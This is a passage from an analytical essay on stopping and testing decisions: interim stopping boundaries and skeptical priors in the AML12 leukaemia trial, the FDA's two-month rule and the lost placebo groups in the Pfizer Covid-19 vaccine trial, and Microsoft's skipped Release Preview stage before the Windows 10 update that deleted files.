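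*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the O'Brien–Fleming rule as a formula. The test statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, must exceed a constant divided by the square root of the information collected. With five evenly spaced looks and an overall false positive rate of 5%, the statistic must exceed 2.04/√*t*, where *t* is the share of the planned information. The resulting p-values are:

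| Share of information | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.016 |
| 60% | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

AML12's two reviews roughly match the first two rows of the table. Their p-values, 0.003 and 0.002, would have crossed the Pocock boundary at both reviews, but not either of the other two boundaries.

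Reviews rarely fall at exact fifths of a trial, and *alpha spending* allows for this. Alpha is the overall false positive rate that the organizers will accept, usually 5%. Before the trial, they choose a function that sets how much of alpha they may have used by each point, from none at the start to all at the end. At each look, they set the boundary so that the total chance of a false positive up to that point equals the function's value. They can then look at 53% of the information instead of 50% and still keep the overall false positive rate within alpha.

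*Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* refers to a spending function, devised by David DeMets and Gordon Lan, that approximates the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. For an overall rate of 5%, it is

α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√*t*)

where Φ is again the area under the normal curve to the left of a point. At 22% of the information, the function allows 0.000025, so AML12's first result was far from enough. At 37%, it allows 0.0013, so the second result, at 0.002, fell just short. These shares treat the later analysis as the planned end of the trial. If the plan had called for slightly less information, so that the second review came at 40%, the result would have reached the boundary.

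A trial of a stroke treatment in Brazil shows how much the decision to stop depends on the choice of boundary. The trial, described by Ciolino and colleagues, compared standard care with and without thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot. At the first look, with 25% of the planned patients, the p-value was 0.004, slightly weaker evidence than AML12's first result. But the plan allowed stopping at a one-sided p-value of 0.0125, and the trial stopped. The odds ratio in favor of thrombectomy was 2.24 at that look and 2.28 after the investigators included everyone already enrolled.

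Wheatley and Clayton concluded that trials should not use fixed stopping rules based on a predetermined p-value, and that a committee should also consider whether the effect is plausible. AML12 supports considering plausibility better than it supports rejecting fixed rules, because the trial would have continued under two of the three standard boundaries without any judgment about plausibility. Ciolino and colleagues take a middle position, in which organizers set the boundary in advance and the committee treats it as a guide.

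A committee used that freedom in a trial of mattresses for preventing pressure sores during surgery. At the first look, with 181 patients, the result was past the stopping boundary, but the committee continued because it wanted a larger and more convincing trial. The result was back inside the boundary at the second look and crossed it again at the third. The trial ended with 446 patients and a clear difference. Based on figures from Grant and colleagues, the odds of a sore differed between the two mattresses by a factor of about 3.2 at the first look and 2.2 at the end. Continuing the trial lowered the estimate considerably, even though the benefit was real.

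### The argument for stopping in 1998

The plausibility judgment would have been hard to defend to a patient who had just drawn four courses. The case for stopping has four premises:

1. If five courses are better than four, each new patient assigned to four faces an avoidable risk of death.
2. The committee's first duty is to the patients in the trial.
3. The strength of the evidence depends on the data, and not on when the investigators had planned to stop.
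4. The data in 1998 strongly favored five courses.

Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, describe the conflict behind the first premise. Patients about to join a trial have an interest in avoiding the treatment that seems worse, while everyone else has an interest in a reasonably definitive answer. Most of the commentators Grant and colleagues reviewed accept the second premise but add that a committee also has duties to future patients.

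The third premise follows from the *likelihood principle*. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown effect. According to the principle, it contains all the evidence that the data provide about the effect. The American statistician Leonard Savage championed this view, and James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended it in a 1984 book.

Suppose that investigators give one patient in each of 12 matched pairs a new treatment and the other the old one, and that the new treatment does better in nine pairs. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the treatments are equally good, but it also depends on when the investigators planned to stop. If they planned to study exactly 12 pairs, it is the chance that the new treatment would win nine or more, which is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If they planned to continue until the old treatment had won three times, it is the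 chance of needing at least 12 pairs, which is 67/2,048, or 3.3%. The same results are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

If the new treatment does better in each pair with probability θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³ in both cases. The plan changes only a constant factor, because the decision to stop depends on results the investigators have already seen and adds no information about θ. Grant and colleagues quote the statistician Paul Meier, who found it "hard indeed to accept" that an investigator's peeking should affect his own judgment of honestly reported data.

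For the fourth premise, the first AML12 result was about 100 times more probable if the true hazard ratio was 0.47 than if the fifth course made no difference. The result at the second review was about 140 times more probable if the true hazard ratio was 0.55 than if the course made no difference.

Some evidence also suggests that when trials stop early for benefit, later analyses confirm the benefit. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer*, which argues for earlier looks at promising cancer drugs, cites an analysis of 18 US cancer trials that stopped early with positive results. In 17 of them, the effect at the final analysis was similar to or only modestly smaller than the effect when the trial stopped. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the final analysis still includes the data that led to the stop, along with any luck in those data.

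### Skeptical priors

One reply is to reject the third premise. A regulator that judges many drugs needs to know how often its procedures will approve a useless one, and that depends on the stopping rule. Grant and colleagues describe this as a form of quality control. It is a good reason for regulators to insist on boundaries, but it doesn't help a committee decide what to believe about the trial it is monitoring.

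A committee can fully accept the likelihood principle and still continue a trial. The ratio of 100 to 1 compares no effect with the hazard ratio that best fits the data, 0.47, which the committee did not find believable. In Bayesian statistics, investigators express their beliefs before the trial as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible effects, and then update it with the data. A skeptical prior is centered on no effect and gives little probability to large effects.

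Suppose that, before the trial, the committee had put the chance that a fifth course would cut the death rate by more than a quarter at 1 in 20. With a normal prior centered on no effect, the updated estimate is

ln(updated hazard ratio) = ln(observed hazard ratio) × *I* / (*I* + *I*₀)

where *I* is the information in the data (1 divided by the square of the standard error) and *I*₀ is the information in the prior. At the first review, *I* was about 16 and *I*₀ would have been about 33, so only a third of the observed effect survives on the logarithmic scale. The hazard ratio moves from 0.47 to 0.78, and the probability of any benefit is about 96%.

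Grant and colleagues mention a possible rule of stopping a trial when the probability of benefit exceeds 97.5%. AML12 would have met this rule at the second review, when this prior gives a probability of about 98%. If the committee had instead put a 1 in 20 chance on a reduction of more than a fifth, the probability would have been about 97%, and the trial would have continued. Such a small difference in opinion should not decide whether a trial stops, and this dependence on a subjective choice is a standard objection to Bayesian monitoring. Even so, both priors would have lowered the estimated reduction in deaths from an apparent half to about 16% to 24%.

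Skeptical priors also explain how the likelihood principle can be right even though early stopping misleads people. If the prior matches how often such treatments work, and how well, the updated estimates are correct on average, even among trials that stop early. People overestimate the effect when they accept the raw estimate without combining it with the prior.

Past trials give good reason to be skeptical of huge effects. In the University of Oxford's *The role of randomised trials in surgery*, a surgeon describes a search for trials that found a new treatment five times better than the old one. In more than a third of these cases, a later trial found no significant advantage.

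### Later deaths and future patients

Patients on four courses were worse off only if five courses were better over the whole period that mattered to them. The first review was based on roughly 65 deaths and took place less than four years after recruitment began, too early to show later relapses and slow side effects. Burnett and colleagues followed survival to eight years, by which time 62% of the trial's patients had died.

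For that reason, waiting does not necessarily sacrifice the patients in the trial for the benefit of others. Peter Armitage makes this point in a discussion that Grant and colleagues quote. A doctor who cares only about their own patient may still want to see other outcomes, and how the disease develops, before deciding which treatment is best for that patient.

Future patients have even more at stake, because they will receive whatever the trial seems to support. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* describes how STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer trial, takes them into account. The trial should report early only if the result would convince both those who already favored the treatment and those who doubted it, because doctors will remain divided if the doubters are not convinced.

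If AML12 had stopped in 1998, a fifth course of intensive chemotherapy could have become standard, and any later trial of four courses would have had to withhold what looked like a lifesaving treatment. Because AML12 continued, researchers could keep testing the number of courses. According to the University of Birmingham, the next trial, AML15, kept comparing four courses with five in patients under 45, using a different drug for the fifth. *Defining the Optimal Total Number of Chemotherapy Courses in Younger Patients* (Burnett, Russell and colleagues, 2020) reports that AML17 later compared four courses with three.

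## Covid-19 vaccines: a two-month rule that held and a two-year plan that did not

In November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech had a more striking early result than any the AML12 committee saw. Their Covid-19 vaccine appeared to prevent more than 90% of cases, in a pandemic that had already killed over 1.2 million people. They still had to wait to request FDA authorization, because the agency wanted at least half of the trial's participants to have two months of follow-up after their second dose. The FDA kept that requirement despite objections from the White House. The companies also planned to follow participants for two years, but most of the placebo group took the vaccine within a few months of its authorization.

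### The look that Pfizer dropped

The trial began on July 27, 2020. Half of the participants received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the companies counted how many in each group later fell ill with Covid-19. With groups of equal size, a vaccine's efficacy is 1 minus the number of cases in the vaccine group divided by the number in the placebo group. The published protocol scheduled looks by number of cases, and set a minimum efficacy for each:

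| Total cases | Lowest efficacy that counted as success |
|---|---|
| 32 | 76.9% |
| 62 | 68.1% |
| 92 | 62.7% |
| 120 | 58.8% |
| 164 (final) | 52.3% |

At the first look, for example, no more than six of the 32 cases could be in the vaccine group. Crossing this boundary would let the companies seek an emergency use authorization, which allows the use of an unapproved product during a declared emergency, while the trial continued. PROWESS, by contrast, had ended when its results crossed the boundary.

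Langreth, Kresge and Griffin (2020) reported in *Pfizer and BioNTech take the lead after study shows their vaccine prevents* that some medical experts thought 32 cases were too few for a first analysis, and that other vaccine companies planned to wait longer. Pfizer and BioNTech had expected the result of that analysis at the end of October. In late October they decided to skip it, and told their laboratory to leave samples in storage while they discussed the change with the FDA. The FDA knew about this, according to a news article reposted by NATAP, an AIDS treatment advocacy group. The discussions led to a new minimum of 62 cases. Testing resumed on November 4, and there were 94 cases by the time the monitoring committee met on November 8.

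This change required more evidence rather than less, and only a few statisticians at Pfizer could see which group the cases came from. But it also shows that a company can control when an interim analysis happens, without knowing the results, by deciding when to test the samples.

November 4 was the day after the US presidential election, and people still argue about the reason for the delay. BioPharma-Reporter's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is ‘more than 90% effective’* (2020) attributes it to "operational reasons". A news report archived by News Sniffer attributes it to Pfizer chief executive Albert Bourla's fear that the results would otherwise not convince regulators. In a letter, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) described an allegation it had received through the drug company GSK. Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer vaccine executive, had supposedly told GSK that senior Pfizer researchers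 deliberately slowed testing until after the election. Aboulenein and Erman reported that Dormitzer said people had misinterpreted his comments. The stored samples are consistent with these accounts. Storing them affected when the public heard the result, but probably not when the companies could apply for authorization, because the safety data were not ready.

Chance alone was very unlikely to have produced the result. An efficacy above 90% meant that at most eight or nine of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group. Before the trial, people had expected the first vaccines to be 60% to 70% effective. If the true figure had been 70%, the chance of eight or fewer cases in the vaccine group would have been about 1 in 5,000. If it had been 30%, the chance would have been less than two in a trillion. The evidence was overwhelming, unlike in AML12, where the committee had doubted a surprisingly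 large effect because the evidence for it was modest. But the result covered only short-term protection, because most participants had received their second dose quite recently.

### Why two months

The FDA's October 2020 guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, required an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. The agency also wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose. To check whether a vaccine might make later infections worse, it wanted enough severe cases to compare the groups, and suggested that five in the placebo group would generally be sufficient.

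*Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports how Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, explained the choice of two months at a conference. The agency was worried about reactions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and inflammation of the spinal cord or blood vessels. These tend to appear within six weeks to two months of vaccination. Once the median participant had been followed for two months, the trial would also very likely have at least 3,000 people with enough follow-up, the number the FDA normally prefers.

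The two-month median was a stronger safety check in a trial this large. About 19,500 people had received two doses of the vaccine by November 8, and a two-month median meant that at least half of them, about 9,700, would have been followed for that long. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a particular harm among those 9,700 would limit its rate to about 1 in 3,000.

In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, added a reason related to efficacy. The first antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination, so a trial with only a month of follow-up might measure early protection that was about to fade. A sharp decline might start to show in the second month.

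The two-month follow-up period was a compromise. The FDA generally requires six months of safety follow-up for full approval of a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its emergency listing. Krause and Gruber acknowledged that the new technology in some vaccines could justify a longer wait. They defended two months by citing past experience of when side effects appear, the urgency of the pandemic, and the high efficacy that the FDA would demand.

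### Resistance from the White House

The guidance was not legally binding, and the FDA needed the administration's clearance to publish it. The fullest account of what followed is a 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel. The report relied heavily on an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner at the time.

Hahn said the agency had told manufacturers about the two-month requirement informally during the summer, while they were designing their trials. In September it sent the formal draft to the health department and the White House, and officials at both questioned the follow-up period. On September 23, President Donald Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. A senior official told reporters there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to the Las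 Vegas Review-Journal's *White House blocks updated FDA guidelines on vaccine approval*.

On October 6, the FDA published the same advice in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers, without asking for approval. Hahn told the White House beforehand that the papers were coming. Later that day Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, called to say the formal guidance could go ahead. Zimmer and Weiland (2020) described this as an abrupt reversal that surprised senior FDA officials.

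The dispute was about the schedule, since there were no good results yet to reassure anyone. Trump had repeatedly called for a vaccine before the election, and he said publicly that the guidance would make that harder. Hahn refused to change it, reasoning that the press would report any changes and confidence in the vaccine would fall.

Manufacturers already had the FDA's advice, so the administration could not easily undo it by delaying a document. They also had their own reasons to comply. Nine companies had pledged in September not to seek authorization until they had shown safety and efficacy in a large trial, and any company that ignored the advice would still have needed the FDA to authorize its vaccine.

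The first good news came on November 9, when the companies announced the 94-case result. Pfizer (2020) said the same day that it would apply once it had the required two months of safety data, which it expected in the third week of November. It applied on November 20. The FDA's advisers met on December 10, and the agency authorized the vaccine the next day. Hahn recalled an angry call from Meadows around that time, which he thought might have contained a threat to his job, but the vaccine had already met the two-month condition.

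### What the wait cost

If the companies had applied on November 9 and the FDA had taken the same three weeks, Americans would have had the vaccine 11 days earlier. If the companies had kept the interim analysis at 32 cases and applied at the end of October, Americans would have had it about 20 days earlier. Authorization would still have come after the election, unless the FDA had reviewed the application within days.

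Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the two-month rule. None of the first 94 cases was severe, so on November 9 the companies could not have met the condition on severe disease either. They had the evidence to meet it on November 18, when they announced the final analysis of 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Ten cases were severe, nine of them in the placebo group. Counting from that date, the safety follow-up delayed the application by about two days.

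Any delay mattered, because Covid-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day in early November and more than 2,000 by mid-December. But the companies kept making doses, so waiting postponed the first injections without reducing the supply. They expected to produce at most 50 million doses worldwide in 2020, enough for 25 million people.

### How the placebo groups disappeared

Pfizer had planned to monitor participants for two years after their second dose. Moderna, whose similar vaccine the FDA authorized on December 18, had a comparable plan for its trial of about 30,000 people. The FDA wanted both companies to keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible. It said in its guidance that an authorization was not in itself a reason to stop blinded follow-up.

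Both companies nevertheless amended their protocols in December so that participants could learn which injection they had received and those given placebo could get the vaccine. Pfizer at first made the offer as participants became eligible under national or local rules, which gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. Moderna offered the vaccine to its placebo group more generally.

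By March 13, 2021, about 19,500 of Pfizer's roughly 22,000 placebo recipients had taken at least one dose of the vaccine. By then, about 55% of the people originally assigned to the vaccine had been in the trial for six months after their second dose, but only 8% of the vaccine group and 6% of the placebo group had spent all six months blinded. Moderna's blinded phase ended with a median follow-up of 5.3 months.

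Record-keeping also suffered. In August 2021 the FDA asked Pfizer how many placebo recipients had declined the vaccine after unblinding. Pfizer could not supply all the numbers in its reply, which became public through a freedom-of-information lawsuit against the FDA (Pfizer, 2023).

The companies shortened a planned comparison because the vaccine worked, so they did not obtain the two years of controlled evidence. This was a form of erosion, though they did it openly and for a reason that many people found compelling.

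### Should the volunteers have stayed on placebo?

Between mid-November and mid-March, about 700 people in Pfizer's placebo group and about 70 in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid-19, even though placebo recipients were leaving to be vaccinated. Pfizer (2021) reported that the vaccine was 100% effective against severe disease as defined by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so every such case had occurred in the placebo group. The volunteers had accepted the risks of an untested vaccine for everyone else's benefit, and it seemed unfair to ask them to stay unprotected through the worst winter of the pandemic.

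The case for keeping volunteers on placebo starts with the vaccine shortage. A healthy 30-year-old outside the trial could not get a dose in January 2021, so a volunteer of the same age on placebo was no worse off than if they had never joined. Krause and Gruber also argued that the trials still had to measure how long protection lasted and whether the vaccine could make later infections worse. Other, possibly better vaccines needed placebo groups too. On this view, the hundreds of millions of people about to take the vaccine had a strong interest in knowing what it would do in its second year.

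But the scarcity argument weakened as more people became eligible for vaccination, and by April 2021 all American adults were. Volunteers were free to leave the trials, and many could guess their group from whether the injections had given them a fever. The first to leave would have been the health workers and older people who qualified first, who were also among those most at risk from infection. A placebo group that lasted two years would therefore have been small and self-selected, and the companies could not have kept the randomized comparison they had planned.

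### Blinded crossover

In December 2020, Steven Goodman, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, proposed a compromise to the FDA's advisers called a *blinded crossover*. Every participant returns for a second set of injections, in which the placebo group gets the vaccine and the vaccine group gets placebo, and nobody is told the order. Everyone gets the vaccine, but the trial still has two randomized groups, one vaccinated several months before the other.

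Comparing them shows whether protection fades. If both groups face the same exposure to the virus, then

(case rate in early group) / (case rate in late group) = (1 − *E*₁) / (1 − *E*₂)

where *E*₁ is the efficacy of the older vaccination and *E*₂ that of the newer one. Suppose that the newer vaccination is 95% effective, as the placebo-controlled phase showed, and that the early group has twice as many cases. The early group's efficacy is then 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 90%. The crossover also gives researchers a second randomized test of short-term side effects, because one group receives the vaccine while the other receives placebo.

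The design has drawbacks. Participants need extra injections and don't know when they became protected, and staff must give those injections while the same clinics may also be vaccinating the public. The design also cannot reveal a slow harm that eventually affects both groups equally. Pfizer and Moderna considered the design too burdensome and chose open unblinding. Novavax started a blinded crossover in April 2021 in its trial of a different vaccine, which had about 30,000 participants, so the design was feasible on that scale. Novavax had an extra incentive, since its volunteers could otherwise leave for vaccines the FDA had already authorized.

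Moderna still got some evidence about how long protection lasted. In July and August 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant was spreading, it compared participants vaccinated at the start of the trial with those who had received placebo first and the vaccine later. The early group had received their first dose a median of 13 months before, and the later group 8 months before. The early group had 77 cases per 1,000 person-years, about 1.6 times the later group's 49. Protection had apparently faded, though participants knew when they had been vaccinated and may have behaved differently because of it.

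The ratio could not show how much protection remained, because the trial no longer had an unvaccinated group for comparison. The earlier vaccination would have been about 84% effective against Delta if the later one was 90% effective, but about 69% effective if the later one was only 80% effective.

### Measuring protection without a control group

Pfizer's researchers had seen protection begin to decline before they lost their placebo group. Efficacy was 96% in the first two months after the second dose, 90% in the next two, and 84% after four months. Vaccinated people's risk had therefore risen from about 4% of the placebo group's to about 16%. Whether the decline would continue became one of the main questions in the debate over booster doses that summer.

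Researchers had to study how long protection lasted largely from health records in countries such as Israel, by comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones or people vaccinated at different times. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in age, caution and how often they get tested. The unvaccinated also gain immunity as they catch the virus, which can make a vaccine seem to fade when it has not. Suppose a vaccine steadily prevents 90% of infections, but 40% of the unvaccinated are already immune after catching the virus. The unvaccinated group then has only 60% of its original risk, and a simple comparison gives an efficacy of 1 − 0.1/0.6, or 83%. Researchers can reduce this error by excluding people with a past infection, but health records miss many infections. In a placebo-controlled trial, they can take blood samples from everyone to detect past infections.

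The weaker evidence left experts room to disagree. In September 2021, Krause and Gruber, who were about to leave the FDA, and other scientists argued that the data did not yet justify boosters for the general population. The following month, Pfizer and BioNTech announced results from a new trial of about 10,000 people who had already had two doses. There were 5 Covid-19 cases in the booster group and 109 in the placebo group. A randomized trial could therefore settle whether a booster helped in the short term without keeping anyone unvaccinated, but these results came after several countries had begun giving boosters.

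### Myocarditis

In 2021, doctors discovered that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men after the second dose. The numbers suggest that this risk was not a reason for the companies to run their trials for longer, though it seems like one.

In US reports, the rate after a second Pfizer dose was about 1 in 9,400 for boys aged 16 and 17, and about 1 in 19,000 for men aged 18 to 24. An Israeli study found a rate of about 1 in 6,600 for males aged 16 to 19. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 for all males under 30, and Pfizer's vaccine group of about 22,000 contained 2,000 of them, the expected number of cases would be 0.2. The chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

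A single case would not have proved that the vaccine was the cause, because viruses also cause myocarditis in young men. With two groups of equal size and no cases in the placebo group, the vaccine group would have needed at least six cases for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. When the expected number of cases is 0.2, the chance of six or more is below one in ten million. To expect six cases, the companies would have had to enroll 60,000 young men in each group, and the total of 120,000 is nearly three times the trial's entire enrollment.

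Longer follow-up would not have helped either, because myocarditis from these vaccines usually appears within a week of the dose. Participants followed for two months had already passed the period of greatest risk, and another 22 months would have added almost no cases from the doses they had received.

A more sensitive measurement might have worked better than a longer trial. Researchers in Basel later tested 777 hospital employees after a Moderna booster for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. They attributed signs of mild, temporary heart injury in 22 employees to the vaccine. But in 2020 the companies had no particular reason to look for such injury.

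The myocarditis risk became visible because so many people were vaccinated. Israel, which had vaccinated its population unusually quickly, found early signs in the spring of 2021. By mid-June, Americans had received about 300 million doses of the two vaccines, and on June 25 the FDA added a warning. Myocarditis is rare enough in young men that a cluster within days of a second dose stands out even without a placebo group. Marks had said in October 2020 that the two-month rule was "not perfect," so the FDA would need surveillance after release. When the FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, it required the company to keep studying myocarditis, including its long-term effects.

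The lost placebo groups would have been much more useful for detecting a slow rise in a common illness. Suppose 1% of people develop a condition each year and each group has 20,000 participants. Over two years, about 400 people in the placebo group would develop it, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about a fifth in the vaccine group. Over five months, only about 83 would develop it, and the trial would have the same chance only if the increase were nearly a half. Surveillance detects such effects poorly because the extra cases do not cluster after the injection and vaccinated people differ from unvaccinated people in many other ways.

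## Windows 10 in October 2018: a skipped preview stage

Microsoft, unlike a vaccine maker, doesn't need a regulator's permission to release its product, and it decides for itself how long to test new versions of Windows. On October 2, 2018, it released a major update to Windows 10 without first giving the finished version to the last of its three groups of volunteer testers. The update deleted some users' files, and Microsoft withdrew it within days. Testers had reported similar losses in June and August.

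### How Microsoft tested Windows in 2018

Microsoft used a *staged release*, giving new software to successively larger groups and checking the results between stages. Its engineers first ran each build, or working version of Windows, on their own computers. Builds then went to volunteers called Windows Insiders, in three groups called rings. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Mobile Insider Preview Build 10586.107* (2016) recommends the Fast ring to people who accept some risk to their devices, the Slow ring to people who want less risk, and the Release Preview ring to people who want as little as possible.

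Members of the Release Preview ring normally ran the current public version of Windows and received its patches and drivers early. When a major update was ready, Microsoft also sent them the finished build, making them the last check before public release. Windows Central's *Microsoft prepares 'rerelease' of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* explains that they could test the upgrade from the old public version to the new one, as ordinary customers would install it, while most testers in the other rings moved from one test build to the next.

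This plan was much looser than a drug trial's protocol. Microsoft's guide for testers, *Windows Insider Program overview*, mentions criteria that a build had to meet before moving to the next ring, but it doesn't mention a minimum time in each ring, known as *soak time*. Microsoft customarily sent major updates through Release Preview, though no published rule required it. The Register's *Windows 10 1809* (2018) notes that the previous two major updates had gone through that stage.

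*Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (Liles and Mauceri, 2019) describes how Microsoft judged whether a release was ready. The company's data scientists tracked just over 1,000 measures, such as the time a computer took to connect to Wi-Fi, and the results had to be at least as good as those of the previous release.

The public release was gradual too. Microsoft used a machine-learning model to pick the computers that seemed least likely to have trouble, and offered them the update first. If problems appeared, Microsoft could stop offering the update to similar machines. People who didn't want to wait, whom Microsoft called "seekers", could click "Check for updates" in their settings.

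### Good news about the April update

The preview rings had proved useful for the previous major update, in April 2018. The build Microsoft expected to ship reached Release Preview on April 5, but while it was moving through the rings, Microsoft found faults that could have made more computers crash. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17134 for Fast* (2018) introduced a replacement, which entered Release Preview on April 20 and went to the public ten days later.

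The public rollout then seemed to go very well. In June, Microsoft's *AI powers Windows 10 April 2018 Update rollout* (2018) reported that the update had reached 250 million devices in less than half the time its predecessor took. It also reported 20% fewer system stability problems, higher customer satisfaction, and fewer calls for help. In October, Microsoft's *How to get the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) credited the machine-learning model with the fewest support requests for any Windows 10 release.

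These figures probably made the update look better than it was. Microsoft had deliberately started with computers that the model predicted would do well, and it opened the update to all compatible devices only on the day it announced the June figures. It had used the model only in a limited trial for the previous release, so differences between the two releases could reflect the choice of computers as well as the quality of the software. A rare but serious fault would also have little effect on averages across 250 million devices.

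Some users had a much worse experience. Neowin's *Microsoft's silence on the Windows 10 1809 delay is deafening* describes installing the April update on at least a dozen computers on the first day, with major problems on at least half of them. The writer acknowledged that a dozen machines cannot represent hundreds of millions, but no model had selected these machines.

### What the October update deleted

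The finished October build reached the Fast ring on September 18 and the Slow ring on September 20, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018). It reached Release Preview on October 2, the same day Microsoft released it to the public. At first, only people who manually checked for updates could get it, and Microsoft planned to begin offering it automatically over the following weeks.

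Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) dates the pause to two days into the rollout and explains the cause. Windows lets people redirect a standard folder, such as Documents, to another place, for example a second drive when the main one is full. New files then go to the new location, but old ones stay where they were unless the person moves them.

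After the April update, some people with redirected folders complained about extra, empty copies of those folders. Microsoft added code to the October update to remove the empty copies. Combined with another change to the update process, that code deleted the original folder even if it still had files in it. The person in the example would have kept everything on the second drive and lost every document left on the first. An early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, could also redirect folders when someone turned on automatic saving, so some people who lost files may not have known they had redirected any folders.

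Microsoft said users reported actual data loss in 0.01% of installations, or about 100 in every million. It didn't give the number of installations. The true rate may have been higher, since some people would not have reported the loss or noticed it at once.

The gradual rollout limited the damage because Microsoft started with seekers and could stop before the update reached most of its customers. Windows 10 was running on more than 700 million devices, and at the same rate, updating all of them would have led to about 70,000 reports of lost files.

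On October 9 Microsoft sent a corrected version to the Slow and Release Preview rings. Further fixes followed on October 16 and October 30, including one for a fault in which Windows silently failed to copy files out of a compressed folder. On November 13, Microsoft's *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) reported no further evidence of data loss and announced a slower rollout than the April update's. Microsoft had never before paused and re-released a Windows 10 update in this way.

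### Would the last ring have caught the fault?

Release Preview was a good place to look for this fault because its members would have tested the upgrade from the April update or older builds, and Windows Central reported that the fault mostly affected people making that upgrade. By the rule of three, a fault that affects 1 computer in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 30,000 computers. At that rate, if the ring had 100,000 computers, about ten people would have lost files.

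The size of the ring is the least certain part of this calculation. Liles and Mauceri mention hundreds of thousands of Insiders but do not break that number down by ring, and the Neowin editorial describes use of the Slow and Release Preview rings as "virtually nonexistent". If the ring had only 5,000 computers, the chance of at least one loss would have been about 40%.

Someone at Microsoft would also have had to recognize the reports as serious. Microsoft already had some reports of missing files, so a few more might not have been enough.

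### Reports with few votes

In June, a tester installed a new build and found the Documents folder empty except for one system file. The Register's *Microsoft deletes deleterious file deletion bug from Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) reports that 57 other people clicked to say they had the same question. In August, a tester who lost files after installing a later build posted a similar complaint, and 167 people clicked on that one.

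Testers also used the Feedback Hub, an app for reporting problems and voting for one another's reports. Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem* found several reports of deleted documents there, the earliest about three months old, but most had only 3 to 10 votes. Microsoft also had thousands of other items to consider, including requests for a more modern-looking File Explorer, the program that displays folders. By 2019 it was receiving about 20,000 pieces of feedback a day.

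A vote count measures how many people share a concern, but not how much harm each of them suffers. If 1,000 testers want a better-looking File Explorer and 10 have lost their documents, the design request gets 100 times as many votes. But if losing a folder of documents is 1,000 times as bad as using an unattractive File Explorer, the lost files should count as 10 times more important. A problem that affects few testers can also affect many customers later, because 10 losses among 100,000 testers would become 70,000 among 700 million customers at the same rate.

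Microsoft's automatic measures could also miss a rare fault. In an example from Liles and Mauceri, opening a new tab in the Edge browser passed if it failed no more than 0.15% of the time. A fault that affected 0.01% of installations would have been well below that threshold. Without a measure specifically for missing files, an upgrade that ran smoothly but deleted a folder could have counted as a success.

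Thurrott concluded from the low vote counts that Microsoft had probably never noticed the reports. According to unnamed sources in Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*, engineers did see the reports but mistook them for an older, harmless problem. For two years, a few testers a month had reported missing files after Windows signed them in to a temporary account. Their files were safe in their usual account, and Microsoft had added a message telling them so. When testers began to describe real losses in the same words, the engineers assumed they had already dealt with the problem.

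Neither account is well documented, since one is an inference and the other is anonymous. Both could be true, because engineers have less reason to question a familiar explanation when only a few people complain. Microsoft's response suggests that the low number of reports was at least part of the problem. On October 9 it added a field to the Feedback Hub for testers to indicate how severe a problem was, which it expected would help it monitor the most serious ones "even when feedback volume is low".

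### Why did Microsoft skip the stage?

Microsoft's public explanation came in a tweet from Brandon LeBlanc, a manager of the Insider program. The Register reported that he was replying to a tester who had questioned the point of the Release Preview ring on the day of the release. LeBlanc said Microsoft had made "a small change in our approach". He wrote that the Slow ring had helped identify any show-stopping bugs this time, and that Release Preview would be critical for starting the patches that follow a release.

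If LeBlanc's explanation is complete, Microsoft skipped one stage because an earlier stage had gone well enough. That fits the definition of erosion. It also involves substitution, because Microsoft used the Slow ring in place of the Release Preview ring. The Slow ring was poorly suited to finding this fault because most of its members were not upgrading from the public version.

However, a short tweet is weak evidence of how a company made a decision. LeBlanc did not mention the good figures from April. On launch day, Microsoft cited those figures to support its method for choosing computers, but not to justify skipping a ring. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) described the company's testing at length and again pointed to falling numbers of support calls, but did not explain the skipped stage. The Neowin editorial speculated that Microsoft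 wanted to push updates out more aggressively, but gave no direct evidence. The public record does not establish who made the decision, or whether the April results or a deadline influenced it.
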